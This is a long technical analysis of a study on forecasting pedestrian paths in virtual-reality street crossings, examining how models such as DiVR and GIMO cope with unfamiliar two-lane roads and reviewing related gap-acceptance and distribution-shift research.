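Removing the graph raised the ADE by 16% on simple tasks and 36% on complex ones, and the FDE by 35% and 45%. Removing gaze had a smaller effect, between 10% and 16% in every column. Franco Gallo and colleagues conclude that the graph matters more than gaze, which holds for five of the six comparisons. The exception is the ADE under simulated low vision, where the model did slightly worse without gaze than without the graph.

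The graph made the largest difference on complex tasks, perhaps because it includes the traffic-light button and the colour of the light, which are strong clues to whether a person is about to cross. In one scene from the paper, a participant had just thrown something in a bin and was about to walk to the button. GIMO forecast that they would cross at once, whereas DiVR-Het forecast the path to the button. In another, a participant was waiting for the light to change. GIMO again forecast that they would start crossing, whereas DiVR-Het forecast that they would stay where they were.

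A model can learn what a red light means from any street that has one, but it cannot learn how a wider road changes the way people walk from recordings in which every road has one lane. The results of the ablation and the two-lane test are therefore compatible. The graph can help on streets like those the model was trained on and still add nothing on a street where its values fall outside the training range.

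The ablation may exaggerate the graph's value. The paper does not specify whether the team retrained DiVR-Het without each input or set that input to zero in a model already trained with it. In the second case, the unfamiliar zeros would cause some of the extra error.

More importantly, the team did not repeat the ablation on two-lane crossings. If zeroing the graph had lowered the error there, that would be good evidence that the graph was making the predictions worse. If the error had risen, the graph would still have been helping, and the two-lane errors would have had another cause. Comparing DiVR with GIMO is a rough substitute, because the models also differ in other ways, including how they combine their inputs.

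### Is this "reasonable resilience"?

Franco Gallo and colleagues describe the two-lane results as "reasonable resilience", given that the roads were 3.5 m wider. They give DiVR's errors as around 1 m and 1.4 m, although the FDE of 1.469 m is closer to 1.5 m. They also show several example forecasts and describe the deviations from the true paths as slight.

The final displacement error (FDE) rose by between 0.49 and 0.64 m, less than a fifth of the extra width. If a forecast ended at the far edge of the first lane while the pedestrian crossed both, its FDE would be 3.5 m, so the average forecast was much more accurate than that. The errors were also clearly smaller than on the return task.

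Even a model trained on many two-lane crossings will probably make somewhat larger errors on them than on single-lane ones, because an error in walking speed has longer to build up. At 1.4 m/s, a person crosses 3.5 m of road in 2.5 seconds and 7 m in 5 seconds. If a model underestimates the walking speed by 0.14 m/s, its forecast is 0.35 m behind by the far side of one lane and 0.70 m behind by the far side of two. Part of the increase in error may therefore come from the longer crossings and not from the lack of two-lane crossings in the training data.

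The 3.5 m is a poor yardstick for the ADE and FDE because it is a property of the road, while they are averages over all the test samples, many of which may have nothing to do with the second lane. Recordings last one to two minutes and include picking up objects, pressing buttons and waiting. If a participant crosses a two-lane road twice, taking 5 seconds each time, a five-second forecast overlaps with a crossing only if it starts during the crossing or in the 5 seconds before it. Those periods add up to about 20 seconds, or between a sixth and a third of the recording.

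If DiVR-Hom's entire 0.63 m rise in FDE came from those samples, their final error would have risen by 1.9 to 3.8 m, at least half the width of the added lane. The true rise is probably smaller, because the wider road also moved the far pavement and perhaps some of the objects, which could have worsened forecasts away from the road too. Still, a modest average rise is compatible with very large errors during the crossing itself. A handful of example plots cannot rule this out, because they do not show how common large errors were.

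The comparison with GIMO also counts against calling DiVR resilient. The DiVR models' errors rose more than GIMO's, both in metres and as a percentage, even though DiVR had more precise information about the new road. The MLP, which receives only past positions, had an ADE of 0.854 m and an FDE of 1.512 m in the main comparison, on familiar roads. On two-lane roads, the three more elaborate models had about the same FDE as this and a higher ADE. The test walks were different, so the comparison is rough, but the three models lost about as much accuracy on unfamiliar roads as they had gained over the much simpler MLP on familiar ones.

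DiVR's average error was nearly twice as high on two-lane roads as in the test on unseen people. The forecasts did not break down completely, but the results do not show that they were resilient.

### How the error grows during a forecast

An ADE of 1 m could mean that forecasts were accurate for three seconds and then went badly wrong, or that they were wrong almost from the start. Franco Gallo and colleagues do not report the error at each time step, but the ratio of ADE to FDE gives some information about it.

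The simplest case is a forecast with a slightly wrong speed or direction. The gap between the forecast and the person then widens by the same amount, c, at every step. With ten steps,

$$ADE = \frac{c\,(1+2+\dots+10)}{10} = 5.5\,c \qquad FDE = 10\,c \qquad \frac{ADE}{FDE} = 0.55$$

Other mistakes give different ratios. If a person speeds up steadily and the model doesn't predict it, the error grows with the square of time, so most of it builds up late. If the model predicts that someone will step off the kerb immediately but they wait another second, the error reaches 1.4 m within that second and then stays there, because the predicted and actual walking speeds are the same.

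| Mistake | Error over the ten steps | ADE / FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for 3 seconds, then a wrong speed | Zero, then a straight rise | 0.25 |
| Steady acceleration missed | Grows with the square of time | 0.39 |
| Wrong speed or direction throughout | Straight rise from zero | 0.55 |
| Sets off one second too early | Quick rise, then level | 0.95 |
| Whole path shifted sideways | Level from the first step | 1.00 |

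The ratios in the paper's results are mostly above 0.55, and for each model the ratio is highest on two-lane roads.

| Model | Main comparison | Unseen people | Two-lane roads | Return task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMO | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| DiVR-Hom | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| DiVR-Het | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

It is possible to put a minimum on the early error. Let e₁ to e₁₀ be the average errors at the ten steps, and assume that none of them is larger than the last one, e₁₀, which is the FDE. The last five steps then add up to at most five times the FDE. The rest of the total has to come from the first five steps:

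$$\frac{e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4+e_5}{5} \;\ge\; 2\,ADE - FDE$$

On the two-lane test, the average error over the first 2.5 seconds works out to at least 0.52 m for GIMO, 0.55 m for DiVR-Hom and 0.68 m for DiVR-Het. If the errors had risen in a straight line from zero to the same final displacement error (FDE), they would have averaged only 0.44 m over that period. So a large part of the two-lane error was already present early in the forecast.

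The high ratio fits errors of timing, such as predicting that people set off or stop at the wrong moment, or paths that are in the wrong place from the start. The models use absolute coordinates, so a path could be misplaced from the start if the participant stands somewhere that was rarely occupied in the single-lane recordings. The ratio counts against the explanation that the models forecast the first lane well and go wrong only when the person continues into the second, because such forecasts would have a ratio well below 0.55 if they began at the kerb.

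However, the evidence for this is indirect. Samples begin at every point of a walk, including the middle of the road. If a pedestrian is already entering the second lane when the forecast begins, a model that predicts as if the road ended there will be wrong immediately. The averages also combine many kinds of walk. If some forecasts have the wrong timing and others miss a change of direction, the ratio for the whole test set can be 0.7 even if no single forecast has that ratio.

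DiVR's training puts extra weight on the last position, which should lower the FDE and so raise the ratio. DiVR-Het has a ratio of about 0.7 even on familiar roads, compared with 0.56 for the MLP. The extra weight could even make the last predicted position more accurate than the one before it, which would violate the assumption behind the minimum. Comparing each model's ratios across tests avoids most of this problem, because the loss function presumably stayed the same. The ratio rose on two-lane roads for all three models, but only by 0.03 to 0.08.

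On the return task, the ratios for both versions of DiVR fell to 0.57 and 0.53. This would be expected if people turned back while the forecasts continued in the old direction, because the two paths would then separate steadily throughout the forecast. A new road and a new task may therefore cause different kinds of mistake as well as different amounts of error. However, the ratio cannot show whether the forecasts placed people too far into the road or not far enough.

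### What the experiment leaves out

The most important omission is a matched single-lane control. The team could have held back some single-lane walks, tested the same trained models on them and compared the result with the two-lane error. The only errors available for comparison come from models trained on different data. If half of the scenarios had two lanes, for example, the models in the lane test would have trained on only half of the scenarios, while those in the test on unseen people would have trained on all of them. Some of the extra error could therefore come from having less training data.

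A control would also need to match the tasks. In the ablation, the complete DiVR-Het model had an FDE of 0.705 m on simple tasks and 1.218 m on complex ones, a difference of 0.51 m. Its FDE rose by 0.64 m from unseen people to two-lane roads. If the two-lane scenarios contained many more complex tasks, that alone could explain much of the rise in FDE. It would explain less of the rise in ADE, because ADE rose by 0.51 m but differed by only 0.16 m between simple and complex tasks. But this assumes that the training data included those kinds of task. The return task produced larger errors than the second lane did, so a task that appeared only in the two-lane scenarios could account for the whole increase.

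Training a model on two-lane roads and testing it on other two-lane walks would show how hard those walks are to predict even after training on similar roads. If that model's ADE were 0.9 m, most of the 1 m error in the lane test would come from the difficulty of the walks, and more varied training data would do little to reduce it. If its ADE were 0.55 m, nearly half of the error would come from unfamiliarity, which more varied data could reduce.

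The reverse test, training on two-lane roads and testing on single-lane ones, would help separate the same two explanations. If the error rose there too, the likely cause would be a change of layout in either direction. If it did not, either wide roads are harder, or models transfer from wide roads to narrow ones but not from narrow to wide.

None of these tests would show whether the models are worth using on an unfamiliar road. That would require testing a constant-velocity baseline on the two-lane walks, and it is hard to guess how well it would do. A longer crossing includes a longer stretch of steady walking, which the baseline predicts well, but the tasks also involve a lot of stopping, turning and waiting, which it predicts poorly. If the baseline's average error on these walks were 0.8 m, the trained models would be less accurate than a formula that needs no training. If it were 1.6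 m, the models would still be substantially better.

Repeated training runs would be needed to tell which of the three models did best on two-lane roads, where their ADEs are within 8 cm of each other. The overall rise in error is less likely to be due to chance in training, because it occurred in all three models. But all three used the same division of the recordings, so repeating the runs would not reveal a problem with that division. Checking for one would require different groups of single-lane and two-lane streets, and the dataset may not contain enough of them.

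Reporting the error at each time step would show directly what is now inferred from the ADE-to-FDE ratio. It would be even more useful to group the samples by what the person was doing, such as approaching the kerb, waiting or crossing, and to record whether each forecast ended in front of or behind the person. Researchers could calculate all of this from the existing models' forecasts, without any new training.

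### Has the group repeated the test?

No thesis or later paper from the group appears to repeat the two-lane test. In *Towards synergistic solutions for visually-impaired people and artificial vision*, an April 2025 presentation of their research team's work, Cessac, Kornprobst and Wu list Franco Gallo as a PhD student. They summarise the trajectory research as showing that training data should be diverse and that overlooking people with disabilities affects the predictions, but they do not mention road width. The paper they cite for this summary, the group's April 2024 study *Human Trajectory Forecasting in 3D Environments*, varied tasks and vision.

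The *Publications* list that Inria, the French computer-science institute, keeps for CREATTIVE3D is little help in finding a follow-up, because it ends in mid-2024 and omits even the DiVR paper. The project's 2026 paper on visualising the recordings covers how to display what participants did and does not test predictors on new roads.

Other researchers could carry out most of the missing comparisons. The recordings are public, and in December 2024 the team added a description of the columns and labels to *CREATTIVE3D multimodal dataset of user behavior in virtual reality*. Franco Gallo and colleagues published code that prepares the data and runs DiVR on a demonstration sample. Anyone repeating the lane test would first have to identify the two-lane scenarios from the recordings. The constant-velocity baseline would then need only a few lines of code and no training.

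## Why would a second lane mislead a predictor?

A five-second forecast covers the whole crossing of a single-lane road, but not of a two-lane one. At 1.3 m/s, a pedestrian takes 2.7 seconds to cross a 3.5 m lane and 5.4 seconds to cross 7 m. If the forecast begins as the person steps off the kerb, its last position should be on the far pavement of a single-lane road, but half a metre short of the far kerb on a two-lane road.

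### A worked example

Suppose a model has learned from single-lane recordings that people stop when they reach the far pavement, because their next task is there. On a two-lane road, it still stops the person after 3.5 m, which is now the middle of the road. This is an illustration, not a finding about GIMO or DiVR. With two positions a second and a steady pace, the first five predicted positions are correct. After that the person walks on while the forecast stands still:

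$$ADE = \frac{0.40+1.05+1.70+2.35+3.00}{10} = 0.85\ \text{m} \qquad FDE = 3.00\ \text{m}$$

The errors depend heavily on the starting point. In the table below, the person walks steadily and stops on the far pavement, 7 m from the near kerb. Once the person is more than 3.5 m into the road, the model predicts that they will stay where they are.

| Where the forecast starts | ADE | FDE | ADE / FDE |
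|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m before the kerb | 0 m | 0 m | – |
| 1.3 m before the kerb | 0.32 m | 1.70 m | 0.19 |
| At the kerb | 0.85 m | 3.00 m | 0.28 |
| Middle of the first lane | 1.80 m | 3.50 m | 0.51 |
| Line between the lanes | 2.73 m | 3.50 m | 0.78 |
| Middle of the second lane | 1.60 m | 1.75 m | 0.91 |

If forecasts start at evenly spaced points along the whole walk, the average error from stopping people one lane too early grows linearly over the forecast, giving an overall ADE-to-FDE ratio of 0.55. The three models in the lane test had ratios of 0.67 to 0.73. Their ratios on familiar roads were already above 0.6, so adding this error should have lowered them, but all three rose. Stopping people too early is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. It would fit the results better if most of the affected forecasts began around the middle of the road, or if other errors were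 present from the first step.

The example also shows that the second lane misleads only a model that has learned where crossings end. The constant-velocity baseline, which has not learned this, would make no error here until the person stopped at the far side.

### How people cross two lanes

At crossings without a traffic light, people often cross a wide road differently from a narrow one, whereas the example so far has assumed that they only take longer. On a one-lane road, a pedestrian has one gap to judge, the time until the next car arrives. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three gaps on a two-lane road: the near-lane gap, the far-lane gap, and a synchronised gap for both lanes together. If the next car is 7 seconds away in the near lane and 5 seconds away in the far lane, the synchronised gap is 5 seconds.

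Pedestrians can change these gaps by walking sideways. If near-lane traffic comes from the left and far-lane traffic from the right, moving left shortens the near-lane gap and lengthens the far-lane one. The team used recordings from a virtual two-lane road, where cars drove at 30 km/h with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds. Sixty people in Japan and sixty in Germany took part, and those in Japan chose larger gaps on the same road.

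The synchronised gap can be stricter than necessary. At 1.3 m/s, a pedestrian reaches the second lane 2.7 seconds after setting off. A car that passes in that lane after 2 seconds is not in their way, but it still reduces the synchronised gap to 2 seconds. Many pedestrians make use of this by crossing each lane when it has a gap, which researchers call rolling crossing. In one-stage crossing, they wait until they can cross the whole road in one movement. Rolling crossing still takes some planning. *Guiding locomotion in complex, dynamic environments* gives an example in which a person cannot pass between two obstacles in the far lane without hitting one in the near lane, whatever speed they choose.

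*Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements of gap acceptance from many countries, including the critical gap, below which a pedestrian will not attempt to cross. Alver and colleagues (2021) observed 498 people at two unmarked crossings in Izmir, Turkey. At one crossing, the critical gap was 6.2 seconds for the first lane and 5.7 seconds for the second. At the other, it was 4.1 seconds. The critical gap therefore differed more between crossings than between lanes, so a model that had learned the right gap for one lane could still be wrong about the same lane at another crossing.

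People seem to be more cautious on wider roads. Zhao and colleagues (2019) watched 11,500 pedestrians in Shanghai, and Kadali and Vedagiri (2020) analysed 46,170 accepted and rejected traffic gaps in Mumbai. Both found that people were less likely to accept a gap when they had further to walk. Figueroa-Medina and colleagues (2023) compared a one-lane and a two-lane crossing in virtual reality with 48 participants. The average accepted gap was 4.5 seconds, and older participants tended to choose larger gaps on the two-lane street. A model trained on single-lane roads might therefore predict that these people start crossing earlier than they do. This timing error would fit the high ADE-to-FDE ratio in the lane test better than predicting that people stop too soon would.

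The headset can also change the gap people choose. On a two-lane street in Virginia, Angulo and colleagues (2023) measured a critical gap of 5.12 seconds on the real road and 7 seconds in a virtual copy of it. Walking speed did not differ significantly. A predictor trained on virtual crossings without traffic lights could therefore learn realistic walking speeds but unrealistic waiting times.

#### Crossing in one movement or lane by lane

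Pedestrians interrupt or adjust their crossing more often on roads with more lanes. Zhang, Chen and Wei (2019), in *Evaluation of pedestrian crossing behavior and safety at uncontrolled mid-block crosswalks*, studied 3,427 pedestrians at twelve crossings in Wuhan, China, and found that a larger share used rolling crossing and changed speed or direction on roads with more lanes. Conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles were 5.96 times as frequent on six-lane roads as on two-lane ones. For six-lane roads, Ye and colleagues list 10.7% of crossings as single-stage, 23.2% as two-stage (with a stop halfway) and 66.1% as rolling.

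It is hard to predict which way a given pedestrian will cross. *Pedestrian crossing behaviors at uncontrolled multi-lane mid-block crosswalks in developing world* also found that most people at five crossings in Wuhan chose rolling crossing. A statistical model based on factors such as age, gender, waiting time and traffic volume did not predict their choices accurately enough to satisfy the researchers.

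Six-lane roads may be a poor guide to two-lane ones, where the only place to pause is often just a painted line. Janouch, Drescher and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive—Motor Interference in an Ecologically Valid Street Crossing Scenario*, had 124 people cross a simulated street with one 3 m lane in each direction. They included traffic in the far lane partly to see whether anyone would stop in the middle to let it pass, and nobody did. But they had timed the traffic so that even older participants could cross safely, with far-lane cars arriving one second after near-lane ones, and participants walked on a treadmill while holding a handrail. The study is good evidence that a second lane doesn't force people to pause, but weaker evidence about what they do in heavier traffic.

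People may also prefer gaps that suit a lane-by-lane crossing. *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information* describes a bicycle-simulator experiment by Grechkin and colleagues, in which the near-lane gap sometimes opened before the far-lane one. Children and adults accepted more of these staggered gaps than aligned ones, and had 49% more time to spare in the far lane. Cyclists move faster than pedestrians, so the figure may not apply to people on foot.

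Traffic density affects the choice too. *Intend-Wait-Cross* (2022) simulated pedestrians using each strategy. Rolling crossers waited about equally long at the kerb in light and heavy traffic, whereas one-stage crossers waited much longer as traffic increased. One-stage crossers could also get stuck in the road when a car turned or changed lanes after they had set off. A pause between lanes can therefore be unplanned, and the person's earlier movement may then show no sign of it.

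Even people who cross without pausing may change speed. *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021) reports that pedestrians walk faster in shorter traffic gaps, and sometimes run. In *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020), which used a virtual two-lane road, people walked at 1.52 m/s on the pavement and 1.68 m/s while crossing. A forecast that assumed they kept their pavement speed would place them 0.67 m too far back once they had crossed 7 m of road.

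These studies mostly concern crossings without traffic lights. In many of the CREATTIVE3D tasks, a green light largely removed the need to judge gaps in traffic, so changes in behaviour probably account for a smaller share of the error in the lane test than they would on an ordinary street.

### Crossing as a decision under noisy perception

Trajectory predictors learn where people went, while other models simulate how people decide to start crossing. These decision models show what information a second lane adds to that choice. In *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) built a simulated pedestrian that gains 200 points for crossing safely and loses 200 for a collision, with further points lost for delay. A learning program uses trial and error to determine when crossing is worthwhile.

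The simulated pedestrian does not receive the car's exact distance. It estimates the distance d from the angle θ between the horizon and the car:

$$d = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

where h is the height of the eyes, 1.6 m. The angle is slightly wrong each time, and the same mistake matters more for distant cars. An error of 0.1 degrees changes the estimate by about 1 m for a car 30 m away, but by about 4 m for one 60 m away. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a series of noisy measurements, then estimates the car's position and speed.

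With perfect vision, the simulated pedestrian crossed in front of the car every time, whether it was 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away. With noisy vision, it accepted long gaps more often than short ones, as 20 human participants had. For the same gap in seconds, it also crossed more often in front of faster cars, which are further away. The results suggest that this habit, which earlier researchers had treated as a human bias, is a sensible response to uncertain vision. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cars that brake and adds an aversion to objects that rapidly grow larger in view. This later version reproduces people's tendency to set off earlier when a car stops further away.

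Both versions leave out most of what makes a second lane difficult. The human participants saw a two-lane road 5.85 m wide, but only one car approached, and they pressed a button instead of walking. The headset then moved them across at 1.31 m/s. At that speed, crossing half the road takes 2.2 seconds and crossing all of it takes 4.5 seconds. According to the 2023 paper, even the shortest gap, 2.29 seconds, was enough to cross ahead of the car, but this is true only if the person just has to clear the car's lane. With another car in the far lane, participants would have had to judge where that car would be more than two seconds later.

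*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several lanes. Its simulated pedestrian receives noisy information about the two nearest approaching cars in each lane, up to 70 m away, along with the number of lanes, the lane it is in and the distance to the next lane boundary. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, so it can change its decision while crossing. The earlier models decided only once whether to go or wait.

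In 6,000 simulated crossings, the odds of an interrupted crossing were 2.3 times as high in medium traffic as in light traffic, and rose by the same factor again in heavy traffic. If 20% of crossings were interrupted in light traffic, about 37% would be interrupted in medium traffic and 57% in heavy traffic. Real pedestrians have also been observed to interrupt more crossings in heavier traffic, but their rates may differ from the simulated ones. The simulated pedestrian was hit in 7.5% of a further 10,000 crossings, far more often than real people are.

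A simulator for comparing street designs combines the lanes more simply. In *Complete Street Design informed by Multi-Agent Simulation*, Hegde, Khakpour and colleagues (2026) use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for crossing builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\alpha A + \sum_{\ell}\beta_\ell\, s_\ell + \epsilon \qquad \sum_{\ell}\beta_\ell = 1$$

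A is the accumulated evidence, α makes old evidence fade, and ε is random noise. Each approaching lane ℓ contributes a signal s with a weight β, and the weights add up to 1.

With this formula, a clear near lane can outweigh a dangerous far lane. Suppose the near lane has a signal of +1 and a car in the far lane gives a signal of −1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total is +0.4, so evidence for crossing still builds up. This is reasonable for someone who plans to cross lane by lane, but not for someone who plans to cross in one movement, because a single blocked lane makes that unsafe. The formula also has no direct penalty for width. Two lanes with a signal of 0.5 each give the same total as one lane with 0.5, but the people observed in Shanghai and Mumbai were less willing to cross wider roads.

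A trajectory predictor needs some way to learn the relationships in such a formula, though it does not need the formula itself. DiVR's scene graph contains the positions of the cars and the edges of the road, but not the number of lanes or which lane a person is in. Single-lane recordings have no near and far lanes, so the model has no examples from which to learn that a car's lane matters.

### What could go wrong inside the model

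Franco Gallo and colleagues did not repeat their ablation on two-lane crossings or vary the coordinates, scaling or destinations. All the causes discussed below are therefore conjecture for the lane test, although other experiments support some of them.

The models receive each person's absolute position in the 10 by 4 m room. If a single-lane road runs from 2 m to 5.5 m along the room, the 7 m mark is on the far pavement, where people stop, turn round or pick something up. The same mark is in the second lane if a two-lane road runs from 2 m to 9 m, and people there keep walking. A model that has learned to associate this position with stopping will make errors from the first forecast step, and the early errors in the lane test are consistent with this.

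The best support comes from Schöller's test at the Hotel scene, where the error fell sharply when the network received changes in position instead of absolute positions. This change may help less at a road, because the model would not have the kerb's location. It might also learn how long a crossing takes instead of where it ends. The observation window is 3 seconds, slightly longer than a single-lane crossing at 1.3 m/s, so a model could learn that people stop after walking for about 2.7 seconds. Measuring positions from the near kerb would give the model the kerb's location, but would not prevent it from learning the duration either.

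**Scaling fitted to one road width.** Before training, researchers usually rescale coordinates to a standard range, such as 0 to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Franco Gallo and colleagues scaled the coordinates in the scene graph but did not state which minimum and maximum they used. If these came from the single-lane recordings alone, positions on the far side of a wider road could have scaled values above 1, which the model had never received. If the team used the dimensions of the room, every value would stay within the scaled range.

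Scaling each road separately would cause a different problem. If 0 is the near kerb and 1 is the far kerb on every road, a 0.65 m step is 0.19 on a single-lane road but 0.09 on a two-lane road. A person crossing the two-lane road at the usual speed would then appear to be walking at about half that speed, which a model could mistake for hesitation. There is no evidence that Franco Gallo's team scaled roads this way, but anyone repeating the test would need to know the exact method.

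A predictor may have memorised where walks ended on single-lane roads. Participants followed fixed lists of tasks, so many walks probably ended at the same few places, such as a bin or a traffic-light button. DiVR's training puts extra weight on the final position, which encourages memorisation of these places. If a second lane moves the far bin by 3.5 m, a model that still predicts the old location has a final error of up to 3.5 m. DiVR-Hom's FDE rose from 0.84 m on unseen people to 1.47 m on two-lane roads. The whole rise could be explained if about 24% of its forecasts had a final error of 3.5 m and the rest were as accurate as before. Nobody has published the forecasts' end positions, which would show whether they cluster around the old destinations.

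A network can give arbitrary results when a graph value that was constant in training changes. Suppose every single-lane road has its far edge at 0.55 on the scaled axis, and one part of the network computes w × 0.55 + b, where training sets w and b. If the correct result is 1, training could equally well produce w = 1 and b = 0.45, or w = −1 and b = 1.55. On a two-lane road with its far edge at 0.90, the first pair gives 1.35 and the second gives 0.65, and nothing in the training data shows which is better. DiVR's training includes weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero and should reduce such effects. If the single-lane roads were in different places but all had the same width, the far edge would vary, but the distance between the two edges would still be constant, so the same problem could arise.

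Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. When Franco Gallo's team trained the models only on simple tasks with normal vision and tested them on complex tasks, DiVR-Het had an ADE of 0.910 m and GIMO 1.135 m. But on two-lane roads, DiVR-Het did slightly worse than GIMO. The graph may help with a new task because the light colours and object types already appeared in training, and fail on a wider road because the positions did not. However, DiVR-Hom also has a graph, and its error on complex tasks was 1.172 m, slightly higher than GIMO's.

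Unfamiliar graph values are unlikely to explain most of the two-lane error. GIMO has no graph, yet its ADE rose about three-quarters as much as either DiVR version's. GIMO's point cloud was also unfamiliar, because it contained a wider stretch of flat ground than any in training. But absolute coordinates and memorised destinations could have affected all three models.

Extra information about a crossing can reduce errors when the training data cover the conditions in which the model will be used. Kalatian and Farooq (2021), in *A context-aware pedestrian trajectory prediction framework for automated vehicles*, added head direction, distance to approaching cars and features of the surroundings to a recurrent network, and its errors fell. They used virtual reality partly because recordings from automated vehicles contain few suitable crossings. In 350 scenes from the Lyft collection, they found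 no one crossing the road away from a junction.

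## Do other tests on unfamiliar places show the same?

Other predictors also tend to do worse in places missing from their training data, but the results range from about 1% worse to nearly four times the error. None of the tests isolates the number of lanes. Some change the street map, some change the people, and others switch to a different dataset, which changes the roads, cameras, crowds and labels at once.

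### New street maps

Wang and colleagues built a simulated pedestrian for driving simulators and trained it to cross roads in one virtual town. They then tested it on a second map with roughly the same traffic density, both with no further training (zero-shot transfer) and after fine-tuning, a limited amount of extra training on the new map. Each attempt ended when the pedestrian reached the far side, collided with a vehicle or ran out of time after 60 seconds.

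| Setting | Reached the far side | Ran out of time | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original town | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| New map, no further training | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| New map, after fine-tuning | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |

The success rate barely changed on the new map, but collisions rose by 27%. The pedestrian also ran out of time less often there, so more attempts were completed, which may explain a small part of the rise. Among attempts that ended on the far side or in a collision, the share of collisions still rose from 8.4% to 10.4%. Fine-tuning brought it down to 8.7%.

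The figures for the original town come from 10,000 attempts, but the paper gives no count for the new map. A rise of two percentage points would be far too large to attribute to chance if the new map also had 10,000 attempts, but borderline if it had 1,000.

It is unclear whether the new map contained any unfamiliar road widths, because Wang and colleagues do not give its lane counts. The street layout was new, but the crossings may have been of the same kinds as in the training town, which has both two-lane and four-lane roads.

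The simulated pedestrian also receives better information about the road than the predictors in the two-lane test did. Its inputs include lane information, the length of the crossing and the distance to the far side. None of these depends on where in the town the crossing is, so the pedestrian cannot memorise that people stop at a particular spot on the map. Memorised positions are one possible cause of the errors on two-lane roads. The fairly successful transfer here fits that explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the team did not train a version with absolute coordinates for comparison.

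In another test, the team moved the pedestrian to a setting with fewer and slower cars that gave way more readily. Collisions were already rare there without further training, but after fine-tuning the pedestrian ran and stepped back less often and walked across more smoothly. Before fine-tuning, it had been more evasive than the calmer traffic required. A trajectory predictor with the same fault would predict hesitation that did not happen, and counting collisions would not reveal the error.

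Navarro and colleagues isolated the road layout more carefully, although they studied driving scenes, not pedestrian crossings. All their scenes come from the Waymo collection, so the sensors, labels and file format stay the same. They turned each scene's map into a graph and computed a numerical signature of its structure. They grouped scenes with similar signatures and kept the most distinct groups out of training. This split produced the 13% rise in average minADE on unfamiliar road layouts.

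Even this test changes more than the layout, because traffic behaves differently on a high-speed corridor than among crossing roads and parking areas. It also goes from complicated roads to a simpler one, the reverse of the two-lane test. Training on plain corridors and testing on complicated junctions would be a closer match and might well produce a larger loss of accuracy.

The same benchmark shows why a small loss does not necessarily mean a model is good. It includes a deliberately naive predictor that receives neither the map nor the movements of other road users. The table compares this predictor with two stronger networks on the split by crowding. For this split, the team trained the models on scenes with fewer irrelevant road users and tested them on the most crowded scenes after removing the irrelevant ones.

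| Predictor | minADE, familiar scenes | minADE, held-back scenes | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4.819 m | 5.129 m | 6% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.604 m | 2.167 m | 35% |
| Wayformer | 0.922 m | 1.131 m | 23% |

Wayformer lost more accuracy than the naive predictor in percentage terms but was still over four times as accurate, so a model with richer inputs can lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions and keep its lead. In the two-lane test, DiVR also lost more accuracy than GIMO, which uses less information, but DiVR's whole advantage disappeared. The Wayformer comparison favors the naive predictor because that predictor ignores other road users, so the team's removal of road users could not make it less accurate.

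### The same road with different people

Zhang and colleagues kept the map the same, using one virtual two-lane road in both Germany and Japan. They trained separate models on each country's recordings and tested each model on the other country's recordings. Any drop in performance must come from differences between the participants or the recording sessions, not the road.

The models predicted how long a gap in traffic a pedestrian would accept, whether they would use a nearby zebra crossing, and what path they would take. In the table, the results for the first two predictions come from a neural network, and those for the path come from a random forest, which averages the output of many small decision trees.

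| Prediction | Tested on | Trained in the same country | Trained in the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap, average error | Germany | 1.075 s | 1.086 s |
| Accepted gap, average error | Japan | 1.044 s | 1.054 s |
| Zebra crossing use, accuracy | Germany | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Zebra crossing use, accuracy | Japan | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Path, ADE | Germany | 0.414 m | 0.440 m |
| Path, ADE | Japan | 0.423 m | 0.460 m |

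The error in the accepted gap rose by only 1%, even though the participants in Japan were more cautious. Performance dropped more for the zebra crossing, where accuracy was 91% instead of 94%, so the share of wrong predictions was over 50% higher.

Part of this loss comes from testing on new people rather than from changing countries. For the same-country figures in the table, the researchers split the recordings by trial, so a model could be trained on some of a person's crossings and tested on others. In the other country, everyone was new to the model. When the researchers split the data by person, the same-country path errors rose to 0.427 m in Germany and 0.465 m in Japan. The models from the other country had errors of 0.438 m and 0.468 m. In this fairer comparison, changing countries added about 1 cm in Germany and less than half a centimetre in Japan.

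The path model transferred well only when it had enough information about the situation. The model behind the figures above used the distance and speed of the nearest car in each lane and the distance to the zebra crossing, all measured as the person stepped into the road. Without these inputs, it had only information from before that moment, such as the waiting time and the gaps the person had let pass. In that case, with the data split by trial, a neural network trained in Germany had an ADE of 0.950 m in Japan, compared with 0.673 m for one trained in Japan. For people in Japan who walked straight across instead of using the zebra crossing, the error doubled from 0.683 m to 1.378 m.

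A likely reason is that people in the two countries respond differently to the same waiting time but take similar paths once they have chosen where to cross. Their distance to the zebra crossing largely indicates that choice. In terms of distribution shift, leaving out such an informative input made P(y | x) differ more between the countries. The same could happen at a two-lane crossing if a model's inputs don't include which lane each car is in.

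These errors can't be compared in size with those in the two-lane test, because the models received no past positions and predicted the whole crossing at once. But they suggest that unfamiliar people add little error when the road stays the same. Franco Gallo and colleagues likewise found much smaller errors on unseen people than on two-lane roads.

### Crossing-intention models on other recordings

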